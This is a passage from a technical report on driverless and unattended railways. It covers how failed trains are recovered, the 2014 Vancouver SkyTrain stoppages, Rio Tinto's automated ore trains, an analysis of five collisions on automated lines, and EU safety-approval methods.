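A control centre cannot always move a failed train remotely, even with enough operators. If the brakes have jammed or the train's computers have lost contact with the centre, somebody has to go to the train. On a GoA4 train, the passengers have no staff with them until that person arrives.

### Getting a metro train moving again

Unattended metros have several ways to recover a train, and the fastest do not require anyone to travel to it:

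- **Remote reset.** Control-centre staff read the train's alarms and restart the failed equipment. On Chinese fully automatic trains, they can also close a tripped circuit breaker or release a jammed brake.
- **Slow automatic running.** If the signalling equipment on board loses contact with the computer that controls traction and brakes, the control centre can authorise the train to drive itself slowly to the next platform, where staff get on. A technical standard from the Shanghai Municipal Government lists this as creep mode. A similar restricted mode lets a train that has lost its position run slowly until it can locate itself again.
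- **Reversing.** According to the supplier's account in Thales' *The first high passenger density line in China*, trains on Shanghai's Line 14 can return automatically to the previous station after a fire or flood. The control centre first has to clear the track behind the train.
- **Manual driving.** An employee walks to the train from a station, opens the driving desk and takes the train to a platform.
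- **Pushing or pulling.** If the train cannot move under its own power, staff couple another train to it. They may have to release the failed train's brakes by hand first.

Slow running adds little delay on a metro because the stations are close together. Vancouver's two older driverless lines had 33 stations on 49 kilometres in 2014, or one about every 1.5 kilometres. A train limited to 25 km/h would cover that distance in less than four minutes.

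Fully automatic lines in China can divide the work of recovering a stopped train among separate dispatchers for traffic, vehicles, passengers, power and station equipment. If a train stops with a jammed brake, the vehicle dispatcher can look for the fault while the traffic dispatcher holds the trains behind it and the passenger dispatcher talks to the people on board. A single remote operator could not easily diagnose the brake and reassure a frightened passenger at the same time.

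However, the dispatchers must coordinate. The traffic dispatcher must not authorise a movement while the passenger dispatcher is telling people to get off. A 2025 study of Shanghai's Line 15, *全自动运行线路多岗位联动平台的建模与仿真*, describes a simulation platform on which dispatchers and the teams along the line can practise handling faults and emergencies together.

Some steps still need a person on the spot. The Shanghai standard provides for a platform button to confirm that everybody has left a train going out of service. A camera could help with this check, but it might miss a child asleep behind a seat.

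### Keeping passengers on board or letting them out

Passengers on a stopped train can call the control centre through an intercom. A Chinese industry standard, published on the national platform for such standards (全国团体标准信息平台), requires an emergency device in the passenger compartment that connects them directly to the centre. Funke and colleagues also want the operator of a remotely driven train to be able to control its doors.

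It is difficult to decide whether to open the train doors between stations. *Evacuation Solution for Fully Automatic Operation System of Urban Rail Transit*, a Chinese design study, covers evacuation both at a platform and between stations. Passengers leave through the side doors if the line has a raised walkway, or through a door at the end of the train if they must walk along the track. A dispatcher directs them by camera, loudspeaker and intercom. The dangers include falls, passing trains, moving switches and electric shocks from the third rail, which carries the traction power.

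Staying on board is therefore usually safer unless there is smoke, fire or another immediate danger. But if passengers open the doors themselves, the control centre has to cut the power, which leaves the train stuck even if staff might have been able to move it in ten minutes.

### Six hours in Vancouver

Vancouver's SkyTrain had two long stoppages within five days in July 2014. McNeil Management Services' *SkyTrain Service Disruptions on July 17 and July 21, 2014* (2014), an independent review for the transport authority TransLink, describes both. SkyTrain had run without drivers since 1986, and by 2014 the two lines had up to 58 trains in service and carried 250,000 passengers on an average weekday.

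On 17 July, the computer controlling one section of the line lost contact with its trains, and they all stopped, as the designers intended.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:38 pm | The trains stop |
| 5:02 pm | Staff reach the first train |
| About 5:08 pm | Passengers on some trains start to leave without permission |
| 6:38 pm | All passengers are off the affected trains |
| 8:15 pm | Staff start to reconnect the control computers and the trains |
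| 10:33 pm | Normal service resumes |

It was over 20°C outside, and the older trains had no air conditioning. When the control centre received a signal that doors were open, it had no video to check whether anyone was on the track, so it had to assume someone was and cut the power. This also switched off the air conditioning on the newer trains, which gave their passengers a reason to leave too. Some people who stayed on board waited nearly two hours for staff to let them out.

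The wait was longer because an operating rule let only one train at a time be driven by hand, so even a train with an attendant already on board had to wait its turn. If ten trains each needed eight minutes to reach a station, the last would arrive after 80 minutes. McNeil Management Services recommended letting several trains move at once, with each attendant driving slowly enough to stop within the distance they could see. Attendants would have to keep the trains apart by their own judgement, but at low speed that seems a smaller risk than leaving hundreds of people in hot trains above an electrified track.

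Once the passengers were out and the computer was working, staff had to drive each train to a place where the system could recognise it again. Software that could restart trains automatically had been available since at least 1994, but the version SkyTrain installed when it upgraded its control system that year lacked this function.

The second stoppage, on 21 July, began in the control centre. At 12:12 pm an electrician's screwdriver caused a short circuit, which cut off the telephones, the radio, the cameras and most of the screens. The trains were still running, but the staff thought they had stopped. At 12:25 pm they reset the main power switch, which shut down the control computers and stopped every train on both lines. If the staff had known the trains were running, they could have first used an existing procedure to bring them all to stations.

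The computers were working again by 1:13 pm, but getting nearly 60 trains back under automatic control took until 5:17 pm, an average of about four minutes per train. Passengers had again begun to leave the trains after about half an hour. This time the door alarms had failed as well, so the control centre cut the power everywhere.

Nobody was hurt on either day, and the walkway beside the track, the automatic stop and the power cut all worked as intended. Service to passengers was much worse. About 45 attendants and supervisors were on duty on 21 July, fewer than one per train, and they also had to look after 33 stations.

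McNeil Management Services suggested that staff should be able to reach a stopped train within about 20 minutes, where the distance between stations allows. That would leave about ten minutes before passengers might start to climb out. On 17 July, staff reached the first train after 24 minutes, but the evacuation still took two hours. The target needs to cover every stopped train, and staff need permission to move each one when they reach it.

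The review also recommended backup power, automatic restarting and cameras along the whole system, though the cameras could be deferred if staff responded quickly enough. Its 20 recommendations would cost about $71 million in total. TransLink (2014) accepted them all and planned to pay for them over five years.

Staff on the ground also dealt with much smaller problems every day. Sensors on the tracks in stations raised about 450 alarms a month, mostly because of harmless objects, and caused almost 275 emergency stops. Delays usually lasted 3 to 15 minutes, largely because an attendant had to get to the platform and look. A railway with about 15 alarms a day would soon have to reinstate any attendants it had removed to save money.

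### What passengers think of unattended trains

Passengers may accept a train without a driver more readily than one without any staff. Dressler and colleagues asked 519 people in 23 European countries which grade of automation they would find most acceptable for their own journeys.

| Grade | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|
| GoA1 | 10% |
| GoA2 | 36% |
| GoA3 | 47% |
| GoA4 | 7% |

The paper reports that only 7% accepted fully unattended trains, but respondents could choose only one grade. Somebody who prefers GoA3 may still be willing to travel on a GoA4 train. In another question, 35% preferred a human driver, 12% preferred automation and 53% had no preference. The survey therefore shows that most people would like staff on board, but not how many would refuse to travel without them.

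Dressler and colleagues' figures suggest that the absence of staff is a greater concern than cybersecurity, although they describe cybersecurity as the main one. On five-point scales, the need for staff on board scored 3.81 on average, anxiety about cyberattacks 3.55, and general unease about autonomous trains 3.0, the middle of the scale. Each extra point for the need for staff was associated with 41% lower odds of preferring a higher grade of automation, compared with 20% for cybersecurity.

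Earlier studies found that people feared being left alone during an assault or a medical emergency and did not trust someone at a distance to help them. In a more recent survey, respondents who were more open to remote alternatives to on-board staff were also more likely to support autonomous trains, but they rated communication through robots lowest. A railway that removes its attendants would probably do better to have a trained person answer the intercom promptly than to install a chatbot.

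The sample does not represent Europe's passengers. Some respondents were recruited through social media, and the rest came from a commercial panel and were paid €1.50 each. About 61% were men, 58% lived in cities and nearly half came from southern Europe. Only a quarter took the train at least once a week, and 10% had not used one in the past year. Recruitment also seems to have affected the answers, since the odds of preferring autonomous operation, rather than having no preference, were about a quarter as high among the unpaid volunteers as among the paid participants.

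Only about 37% of respondents had used any kind of autonomous transport, so most were also judging something they had never tried. The researchers suggest studying people who already travel on GoA4 lines. These passengers might be more relaxed about unattended trains, unless they had been stranded on one, as passengers in Vancouver were for two hours on a hot train.

### Rio Tinto's ore trains

Rio Tinto's ore railway has no passengers to rescue from a stopped train. Its AutoHaul system has driven trains with nobody on board since July 2018. The trains are 2.4 kilometres long, and the control centre in Perth is about 1,500 kilometres away. Rio Tinto's *How did one of the world's largest robots end up here?* (2019) explains that a train controller in Perth sets the route, and computers on the train and in the centre then control the train's speed and keep it away from other trains.

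The line is open to road traffic at 42 public level crossings, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. Jackson, writing in *Railway Gazette International* in November 2019, reports that the active crossings have lights, barriers and equipment that detects obstacles. Cameras switch on as a train approaches so that the controllers can see the road. If something is in the way, the signalling system shortens the distance that the train may travel so that it stops before the crossing. The train receives permission to continue once the obstacle has gone.

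Elsewhere on the line, a train may still hit an animal or an object. An impact detector on each locomotive then alerts the controller, who watches the recorded video before deciding whether the train may continue.

The response to a fault depends on how dangerous it is. A train with dragging equipment stops automatically. If trackside equipment detects an overheated axle bearing, the train slows to 40 km/h and continues to the next defined stopping place. This resembles creep mode on a metro, but the train may have much further to go.

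If a train cannot continue, Rio Tinto sends one of its "rapid response" teams, made up of former train drivers based around the network. They look for the fault, make minor repairs and then either reset the automation with the control centre's help or drive the train themselves. Jackson gives no response times. Drivers also still work in the ports and coastal yards, take trains through the loading stations at two mines and help trains up some steep slopes. AutoHaul therefore still has many qualified people near the track, even though its trains are called driverless.

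A recovery can nevertheless take hours. The Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024) gives the union's account of one in May 2024. At 8:05 pm on 12 May, a train with three locomotives and 240 wagons broke in two. Rio Tinto sent drivers from two bases and relief locomotives from the port at Cape Lambert. A driver took away the front part, with 18 wagons. Just after midnight, a crew of six was still preparing to couple a relief locomotive to the other 222 wagons. Another automatic train then ran into the back of those wagons. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) reports that Rio Tinto suspended the recovery procedure used that night.

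The union, which is in dispute with the company over the safety of automation, does not record when the crews reached the train. Its account suggests that the recovery had already lasted more than four hours, but one case is weak evidence of how long recoveries usually take.

Some of the delay comes from the length of the trains. Walking the length of one takes about half an hour at an ordinary pace, and probably longer on loose stones in the dark. Crews may not have that long on a slope. *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management*, from Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, describes an ore train that made an emergency stop on a downhill gradient with a driver on board. Its brakes were designed to hold the wagons for only 60 minutes after a communication failure unless the driver took a further step, which the driver missed. The 60 minutes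 ended before the driver had applied enough handbrakes, and the train ran away.

Recovery crews also have to work close to other driverless trains. Red and green lights beside the cab steps show whether it is safe to climb aboard, and Rio Tinto tracks the positions of staff as well as trains. The Australian rail safety regulator, ONRSR, reports that the company has been developing track equipment that makes an AutoHaul train sound its horn and flash its lights before it reaches certain worksites.

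### Freight trains in Europe

European freight railways would find it hard to copy AutoHaul because their trains vary so much, whereas Rio Tinto runs similar trains between its own mines and ports. Rio Tinto fitted 224 locomotives and 13,000 wagons with brakes controlled by an electronic signal, which reaches the whole train almost at once. Funke and colleagues point out that European freight trains generally have no continuous power or data line. They rely on slower air brakes.

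Braking also depends on the length of the train, the distribution of its load, the weather and the settings of the valves on the wagons. The time the brakes take to release varies too, so a remote operator who applies power too soon may pull against wagons whose brakes are still on.

The couplings make restarting on a hill particularly delicate. The usual European screw coupling can take a force of 450 kilonewtons (kN). The force on the coupling behind the locomotives, ignoring friction, is

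F = m(gs + a)

where m is the mass of the wagons, g the acceleration due to gravity, s the slope and a the train's acceleration. For 2,000 tonnes of wagons on a slope of 1 in 100, merely holding them takes 196 kN. Accelerating at 0.1 metres per second squared brings the force to 396 kN. At 0.15, it would be 496 kN, enough to exceed the limit if two locomotives were pulling hard. A remote operator cannot feel the train stretch and jerk, so the software should limit how quickly power builds up.

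These forces are easier to manage at the reduced speed that Funke and colleagues envisage for a failed freight train. But the locomotive must be able to accept remote commands. Some European locomotives are more than 40 years old, and many have no standard connection through which a computer could control the brakes, power or sanding equipment, which improves grip on slippery rails. Others cannot report their faults in enough detail. A train may also have two locomotives that need coordinating, or cross a border where it needs a different pantograph.

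Railways could start with newer locomotives and simpler trains, leaving tank wagons until later. But Funke and colleagues argue that remote driving has to be ready at the same time as GoA4.

### Methods that need a closed or quiet line

An ordinary main line has neither the closed track of a metro nor the light traffic of an ore railway. The table shows how much each recovery method depends on closed track or light traffic.

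| Method | Where it works best | Difficulty on an ordinary main line |
|---|---|---|
| Remote reset | Any line, if the train can still communicate | The track ahead must be clear before the train restarts |
| Slow automatic running | Closed track with stations close together | Level crossings, and long distances between stations |
| Reversing to the previous station | Closed track with the same signalling in both directions | Other trains behind, and often no view to the rear |
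| Pushing by another train | Lines with one type of train | Couplings and brakes may not match |
| Sending staff from a station | Dense city networks | Staff may have to travel a long way by road |
| Walking passengers to a station | Lines with a walkway | Uneven ground, and fast trains on the next track |
| Waiting hours for a recovery crew | Quiet lines without passengers | Passengers on board, and other trains held up |

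Remote reset is the easiest method to transfer from one type of railway to another, because it depends only on the fault and the connection. On a metro, the train can restart immediately after the reset if nothing could have got onto the track. On an open line, the train's sensors or a remote operator must check the track first.

Slow running is harder to transfer. A train at 25 km/h takes 36 minutes to reach a station 15 kilometres away, and passes over every level crossing on the way. If its obstacle detection isn't working, an operator has to watch the video throughout. For empty passenger trains travelling to or from a depot, Funke and colleagues suggest bringing a failed train to the nearest station or depot, where local staff can take over. This is realistic because the trips are short and no passengers are waiting on board.

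Rio Tinto's experience with level crossings is more useful to other railways than its recovery times. Detection equipment and cameras at a crossing would work just as well on a busy passenger line, but a four-hour recovery is tolerable mainly because Rio Tinto's lines carry so little traffic. In 2019 it had 57 trains on 1,700 kilometres of track, or one for every 30 kilometres. Vancouver's SkyTrain lines had one for roughly every 1.7 kilometres, counting both tracks. If trains ran every 108 seconds, as they do at SkyTrain's busiest times, a four-hour blockage would hold up 133 departures in one direction.

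A main line has passengers who cannot wait for hours and long stretches that staff cannot reach within 20 minutes. To run passenger trains there without staff on board, a railway would need crews stationed along the route as well as operators in a control centre. On a quiet rural line, that could easily cost more than keeping one attendant on each train.

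## Accidents on automated lines

Recovering a failed train can be dangerous as well as slow, because staff may have to drive it by hand or override part of the signalling. Two of the five collisions described here happened during recovery or while a train was changing from one mode of operation to another, but in the other three, automation was driving a train in passenger service. The grades of automation given here are inferred from how each train was running, not taken from the accident reports.

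### A train that ran backwards in Yokohama

The Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama is 10.8 kilometres long and has run rubber-tyred trains at GoA4 since 1994. On the evening of 1 June 2019, a train with 25 passengers was due to leave the terminus at Shin-Sugita. It accelerated in the wrong direction and hit the buffer stop at 25 km/h, injuring 17 people, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) traces the accident to a broken wire:

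1. Less than an hour earlier, on an outbound trip, the wire that carries the outbound command to the motors wore through against a steel edge. The motor controllers stored the last direction they had received, so the train kept going.
2. At the far end of the line, the train turned back. The separate wire for the inbound command still worked, so the train returned normally and the controllers stored the inbound direction.
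3. At Shin-Sugita, the trackside equipment ordered the train to go outbound. The command could not reach the motors, and their controllers kept the inbound direction.
4. The train still reported that it was set to go outbound, because the report came from a different wire, which selects the front cab.
5. The trackside equipment gave the command to leave, and the train drove towards the end of the track.

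Two safeguards failed to stop the train as it moved backward toward the buffer stop. The function that detects backward movement worked only if it had a direction command to compare with the wheels' rotation. The overrun protection at the end of the track relied on the antenna at the front of the train, now the end further from the buffer stop. The antenna reached the protected section only after the train had hit the buffer stop and pushed it back 86 mm.

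The designers originally planned to take the direction report from the wires that control the motors. But trains sometimes back up slightly to correct a bad stop, and the report would then have conflicted with the trackside command. The designers used a different wire instead, which avoided these errors but removed a useful check. Japan's six other operators of unattended trains compared several sources for the direction and kept the train still if the sources did not match.

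Two dispatchers were watching all the line's trains and stations on screens. Their first warning was the emergency brake alarm, which came at about the moment of the collision. The train reached the buffer stop in about eight seconds, so they could hardly have stopped it even if one had been looking at the right camera.

A driver probably could have stopped the train before it hit the buffer stop. The Board expects the crew of a staffed train to notice backward running and make an emergency stop, but whether they would have had time here has to be inferred. If the train accelerated steadily over the 24.5 metres to the buffer stop and could brake as hard as the Dutch test train, the brakes had to act within about five seconds. A driver who had just started the train would notice almost at once that it was moving the wrong way. An attendant among the passengers might have noticed too, but would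 have needed an emergency control within reach.

Station staff boarded about three minutes after the collision, and an ambulance crew arrived 12 minutes after that. Shin-Sugita is one of only three staffed stations on the line. At the others, passengers would probably have waited longer for help, and an attendant on board would have made more difference.

The company changed the trains so that the motors run only when they receive a direction command and the emergency brake comes on if the train moves without one. The direction report now comes from the wires that control the motors. The Board also criticised the design process. The railway, the train builder and the equipment suppliers had different ideas about who was responsible for what, and did not examine how the train would behave if it lost the direction command.

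### An operator on board in Washington

The train that crashed near Fort Totten station in Washington on 22 June 2009 was running automatically while an operator in the cab monitored it, which corresponds to GoA2. The operator and eight passengers died, and 52 people went to hospital.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), traced the accident to a faulty track circuit, the electrical equipment that detects a train on a section of track. For five days, this circuit had failed to detect almost every train that passed. On the afternoon of the accident, the operator of the train ahead was driving manually, against the rules, and had slowed to about 40 km/h because of congestion. When the circuit failed to detect this train, the train's permitted speed dropped to zero and it stopped entirely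 inside the faulty section, which the signalling system registered as empty.

The following train had also stopped. About 17 seconds later, the system sent it a command to accelerate to 89 km/h, and it hit the standing train at about 79 km/h.

The operator pressed the emergency brake, but the investigators could not establish when. A curve and a fence prevented her from seeing the whole rear of the standing train until she was 143 metres away. If she had braked at that moment, the trains would still have collided at about 39 km/h, with roughly a quarter of the energy of the actual crash. Braking three seconds later would have raised the collision speed to 71 km/h. The NTSB concluded that she did not have enough time to avoid the collision once the train was in full view.

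She could, however, have seen part of the train ahead from about 360 metres. Judging by the NTSB's collision speeds, her train needed about 175 metres to stop, so braking within about seven seconds of first seeing it might have prevented the accident. But seeing the train ahead is normal on a busy line. The automation had just stopped her train and started it again, as it often did in traffic, and she had no reason to think it was wrong this time. The NTSB thought she had probably come to trust the system.

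The control centre could not have warned her either. Its computers produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds, and the display could return a circuit to normal without anyone acknowledging the alarm. The NTSB did not blame the controllers for missing the danger. With fewer false alarms, the centre would have had five days to get the circuit repaired or send trains through slowly. Acting on the fault in those days seems a more realistic way for a control centre to prevent such an accident than spotting the danger seconds beforehand.

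The circuit's electronics caused the fault by producing a false signal that resembled that of an empty track. After two near-collisions in 2005, the transit authority had developed a test that would have found the fault, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew the procedure. After the accident, the authority began developing a system to detect lost trains in real time and enlarged its safety staff.

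### Two signalling systems at Joo Koon

Drivers were also on board when two trains collided at Joo Koon station on Singapore's East-West Line on 15 November 2017. The driver of the moving train was supervising it in automatic mode (GoA2). At the time, a new signalling system controlled an extension of the line and an older one controlled the rest.

Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision* includes the regulator's first statement. A faulty signalling circuit had removed a software protection from one of the trains, so the signalling system treated it as three cars long instead of six. The train stopped at Joo Koon to let its passengers off because of a signalling problem. Another train stopped 10.7 metres behind it, according to Bernama's *Train was run inadvertently without software protection* (2017). About a minute later, the signalling system started the second train, which hit the one at the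 platform.

Khaw (2018), in *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, said that neither the drivers nor the control centre knew that a train could lose this protection. If they had known, the driver behind could have switched to a restricted manual mode or pressed the emergency stop. The driver tried to brake, but not in time.

Khaw does not say how much time there was to stop the train. If it accelerated at 1 metre per second squared, it would have covered the 10.7 metres in 4.6 seconds. The brakes would have had to act within a little over three seconds to stop it short of the other train.

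That is not much less than a driver would have had in Yokohama, but the problem was harder to recognise. A train entering a station looks normal until it fails to stop, whereas one that sets off backwards is obviously wrong. A person on board is a much better safeguard against a train setting off backwards than against one failing to stop.

Khaw (2018) reported in *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* that the collision injured 37 people, including four staff, and that all had left hospital within a week. The regulator, the Land Transport Authority, found in *Financial penalties imposed on SMRT for two rail incidents* that the train operator, SMRT, had not caused the collision. The software could not handle a particular combination of failures that arose from running two signalling systems on one line.

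The supplier, Thales, corrected the software, and Singapore ran the extension separately until the whole line had the new system. Thales also agreed to set up a simulation facility in Singapore to test signalling before it goes into service. This addresses the actual weakness better than telling drivers to be more alert would have.

### A train driven the wrong way in Kuala Lumpur

On 24 May 2021, a person sent a train the wrong way on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya Line, unlike in Yokohama, where a broken wire was the cause. The line's trains normally run without drivers. WapCar's *MOT* gives the sequence of events from the official investigation. At 6:42 pm the train's main on-board computer failed and a standby took over. The control centre emptied the train and started to return it to the depot remotely, but by 8:13 pm the standby had failed as well.

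A driver then had to reset both computers and drive the train by hand to a point near Dang Wangi station, where it could rejoin the automatic system. According to Malay Mail (2021), the train should have gone south but went the opposite way, towards a driverless train full of passengers. The two trains collided head-on in a tunnel. *Driver of empty train in LRT collision went the wrong way* (Ang, 2021) gives early figures of 47 people seriously injured and 166 with minor injuries.

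The investigation committee found that the driver and the train controller had both missed critical steps and communicated poorly with each other, and that the procedures for drivers had weaknesses, according to The Weekend Leader's *KL metro collision due to non-compliance with operating procedures*. Malaysiakini's *MOT* (2021) reports that the control centre had also let the passenger train move "prematurely".

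The committee's findings suggest that more careful control centre staff could have prevented the accident by holding the passenger train at a station until the driver and controller agreed where the empty train was and which way it was heading. Asking the driver to move a few metres and read out the next trackside marker might have been enough. With both computers out of action, the train presumably had no automatic protection against the mistake.

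Staff on the passenger train would have had much less chance of preventing the collision. A driver might have seen the other train's lights and braked, but could not have stopped the other train. An attendant could still have helped injured passengers afterwards.

### The disputed collision on Rio Tinto's railway

In May 2024, a collision on Rio Tinto's automatic railway in Western Australia damaged 22 wagons and three locomotives while a crew was recovering a broken-down train. Accounts of the collision differ. The rail safety regulator, as quoted in *Fully loaded Rio Tinto's autonomous train crashes in Australia*, at first said that a recovery train had hit the train it was going to retrieve. Rio Tinto said that a loaded automatic train had hit stationary wagons, which agrees with the union's account.

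Mining Review's *Mining giant's safety systems 'catastrophically failed' says industry* reports the union's explanation. The company introduced the "on-site" override command after an earlier collision, and train controllers use it when a locomotive has to approach a disabled train. The union believes that the controllers mistakenly sent it to a loaded automatic train approaching from the south, even though a supervisor has to approve each use. It argues that the command should never have been approved for an automatic train because it was meant for locomotives with drivers.

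Rio Tinto rejected the union's claims and told Trains magazine that, after its reviews, it was confident in the signalling, automation and operating procedures. The company said nobody had been nearby, while the union says six workers got away moments before the impact. The national accident investigator did not take up the case, but the regulator was still investigating in July 2024, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*.

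If the union is right, the system could have prevented the collision by blocking the override to a train with nobody on board. A supervisor's approval is a weaker safeguard, because a supervisor looking at the same screen can easily make the same mistake. A driver on the loaded train might not have helped, since it was the middle of the night and a heavy ore train needs a long distance to stop.

Two months earlier, a train with a human driver had also run into the back of a stationary ore train, at low speed in a yard at Port Hedland. The driver had been under stress and sleeping badly, according to ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024).

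### Manual recovery and changes of mode

The table sets out how far each accident supports the idea that the danger lies in recovery and changes of mode.

| Accident | Recovery or change of mode | Wrong information |
|---|---|---|
| Yokohama | Neither | The train reported the wrong direction |
| Washington | Neither, though the operator of the train ahead was driving by hand | The signalling treated occupied track as empty |
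| Joo Koon | Partly: the line had two signalling systems, and staff were emptying a train after a fault | The signalling treated a six-car train as a three-car one |
| Kuala Lumpur | Both | The driver took the train in the wrong direction |
| Western Australia | Recovery, though the moving train was automatic | In the union's account, the controllers sent a command to the wrong train |

The Kuala Lumpur collision is the only one that manual driving clearly caused. In Washington, slow manual driving helped bring the train ahead to a stop inside the faulty section, but the NTSB notes that congestion could have slowed an automatic train in the same way.

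Several accidents on automated lines happened during or soon after changes to the equipment. The Joo Koon accident happened while Singapore was replacing its signalling. In March 2019, two trains collided in Hong Kong while the railway was testing a new signalling system from the same supplier, although the Land Transport Authority's *Causes for Joo Koon station, Hong Kong MTR incidents different* (2019) says that the causes were not the same. The Washington accident followed recent work on a circuit, and a test that staff did not know about would have exposed the fault. Yokohama is an exception, because the train was six years old and had already made 15 round trips that day.

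Recovery could still be far more dangerous than ordinary running, because it takes up so little of a railway's time. If trains spent 1% of their running time in recovery (an invented figure) and two out of five accidents happened then, an hour of recovery would be about 66 times as dangerous as an hour of ordinary running. These five cases are also not a random sample. People driving by hand in unusual conditions do make mistakes, as when the Dutch remote operator mistook a red signal for yellow, but that doesn't show how often such mistakes lead to accidents on automated lines.

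In all five accidents, a person or a piece of equipment had wrong information about a train (its position, length, direction or identity), and no independent check caught the error in time. This suggests that the railway should compare two separate sources of information before a train moves, and keep it still if they disagree, rather than simply avoid manual driving. The other Japanese operators' trains already did this for the direction of travel. During a manual recovery, a driver and a controller can do the same by radio, as long as each checks the train's position independently instead of repeating what the other has said.

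The accidents give little support to the hope that a control centre will step in at the last moment. None did, and in Kuala Lumpur the centre's own mistakes contributed to the collision. However, a list of accidents leaves out the collisions that controllers or drivers prevented. It therefore does not prove that either is useless, even though the moving train had a driver on board in three of the five accidents.

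### Comparing accident rates

Five selected accidents cannot show whether automated lines are safer than driven ones. That comparison would require data on every serious accident on both kinds of line, and the number of train-kilometres or passenger journeys over which they happened. UITP counted 80 fully automated metro lines in 48 cities at the end of 2020 and says they carry millions of passengers safely every day. These figures indicate how much automated running is uneventful, but they do not compare automated lines with driven ones.

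*Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* used questionnaires and interviews to gather data on 23 metro lines. It examined costs, staffing, capacity and reliability, but not accidents.

Serious collisions are so rare on modern metros that even good records might not show whether automation reduces them. Suppose a driven line has one every 100 years on average. Eighty such lines would average eight per decade. If 80 automated lines had only four in a decade, automation might have halved the risk, but the driven lines would also have four or fewer in about one decade out of ten by chance.

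A lower rate on automated lines could also have little to do with who drives:

- **Closed track.** In September 2019, three months after the Seaside Line accident, an ordinary train with a driver hit a lorry on a level crossing in the same city. The lorry driver died and 77 people on the train were injured. The train driver would have had to make an emergency stop within 1.8 seconds of the warning signal becoming visible, according to Jiji Press' *非常ブレーキ「1.8秒以内」 現場前の信号、反応「困難」* (2021). A line without level crossings cannot have this accident, with or without a driver.
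- **Platform doors.** They keep people from falling or jumping in front of trains. A railway can fit them on a driven line too.
- **Automatic protection.** Stene (2018) reports that the most common cause of fatal train accidents in Europe is a train passing a signal at danger. Dispatching errors and speeding come next. ATP prevents most passed signals and speeding even with a driver at the controls, so a comparison between GoA4 lines and driven lines without ATP would credit automation with benefits that GoA1 already provides.
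- **Newer equipment.** Many automated lines are recent, and new trains tend to protect their passengers better in a crash. In Washington, the leading car of the moving train was of an old type with weak crash protection, and lost about 84% of its length as space in which people could survive. The NTSB had urged the transit authority three years earlier to replace or strengthen these cars.

A line's grade of automation can be a misleading guide to its staffing. Community of Metros' *Research* found that some metros keep attendants on lines that can run unattended. If such a line has few injuries, its attendants may deserve part of the credit, although the statistics would list it under GoA4. Comparisons also depend on which accidents are counted. Another study by the Community of Metros covers passengers hurt on escalators and stairs or at the gap between platform and train. If falls on escalators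 make up most of a railway's total, that total provides almost no information about drivers.

Lines that have switched from drivers to unattended trains, as in Paris and Nuremberg, offer a fairer test because the route and most of the stations stay the same. But a railway may also fit platform doors and new signalling during the conversion, so researchers would need to compare the converted line with driven lines that received the same equipment in the same years. They would also need to count collisions, falls onto the track and injuries during evacuations separately. They should record how long injured or stranded passengers waited for help too, because the absence of staff is most likely to affect that wait, and a count of accidents would not include it.

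## Laws, safety approval and the dispute over removing staff

Accident figures cannot yet show whether trains are safer without drivers, so a railway has to make its case to a safety authority before it removes drivers. It lists what could go wrong, explains what will control each danger, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Three ways to justify a risk

In the EU, main-line railways do this under a 2013 regulation, the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment. A railway that plans a significant change, such as removing the driver, keeps a record of every hazard it can reasonably foresee and of who has to control it. It can then justify each risk in one of three ways:

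- It follows a recognised code of practice that covers the hazard.
- It shows that the new system will be at least as safe as a similar one that already works acceptably in similar conditions.
- It estimates explicitly how often the hazard would hurt people, and how badly.

An independent assessor checks the result. The details may change. *Rapport RISC 109*, from the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen, lists a draft mandate for the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) to review the EU's safety methods.

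IEC 62267, published in 2009, sets safety requirements for metros on exclusive track to make up for the missing driver or attendant. The operator of a new metro can also compare it with dozens of unattended lines already in service. The standard does not cover a regional railway with level crossings, and no comparable line yet carries passengers without staff. Rio Tinto's ore trains pass over 42 public crossings, but they have nobody on board to protect. The operator of a regional railway therefore needs to estimate the risk from its main hazards explicitly.

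Engineers use safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4 to specify how dependable a safety function must be. A SIL 1 function should fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so a SIL 4 function should do so less than once in 100 million hours. The common safety method sets separate targets for technical equipment. A failure that could directly kill a few people should occur no more than once in ten million operating hours, and one that could directly cause a disaster no more than once in a billion hours.

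Testing alone cannot realistically prove failure rates this low. If equipment runs without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its hourly failure rate is about three divided by the number of hours run. Proving a rate of one dangerous failure per ten million hours would therefore take 30 million hours without one, and the Dutch train drove itself for less than ten hours. A thousand trains, each running ten hours a day, would need more than eight years to reach that total.

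Engineers therefore analyse the design instead, working out how each part can fail and adding checks that stop the train when it does. This works for faults such as a broken wire, but a neural network can miss a person while every part is working normally. The targets also apply only to equipment, and nobody can assign a SIL to a remote operator.

### A person on the track

The table traces one hazard, a person on the track, from start to finish to show how much work a railway has to reassign when it removes the driver.

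| Duty | With a driver | Unattended metro | Open line with a remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep people off the track | Fences, where they exist | Tunnels, fences and platform doors | Fences, except at level crossings |
| Notice the person | Driver | Intrusion alarms, if fitted | Sensors on the train or beside the track |
| Sound the horn and brake | Driver | Automatic braking after an alarm | Automation |
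| Stop other trains | Traffic controller, after the driver's call | Control centre | Traffic controller, after the remote operator's call |
| Find out whether the train hit anyone | Driver | Control centre or station staff | Remote operator, using cameras and impact sensors |
| Help an injured person | Driver or on-board staff | Station staff | Whoever can get there first |
| Decide to restart | Driver, with permission | Control centre | Remote operator, with permission |

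The weakest entry in the last column is for helping an injured person, because no sensor or remote operator can do that. A safety case for an open line should specify who would go to help and how long they would take to arrive.

A simple estimate shows how fences and sensors can compensate for each other. The number of people hit in a year is

H = n(1 − p)

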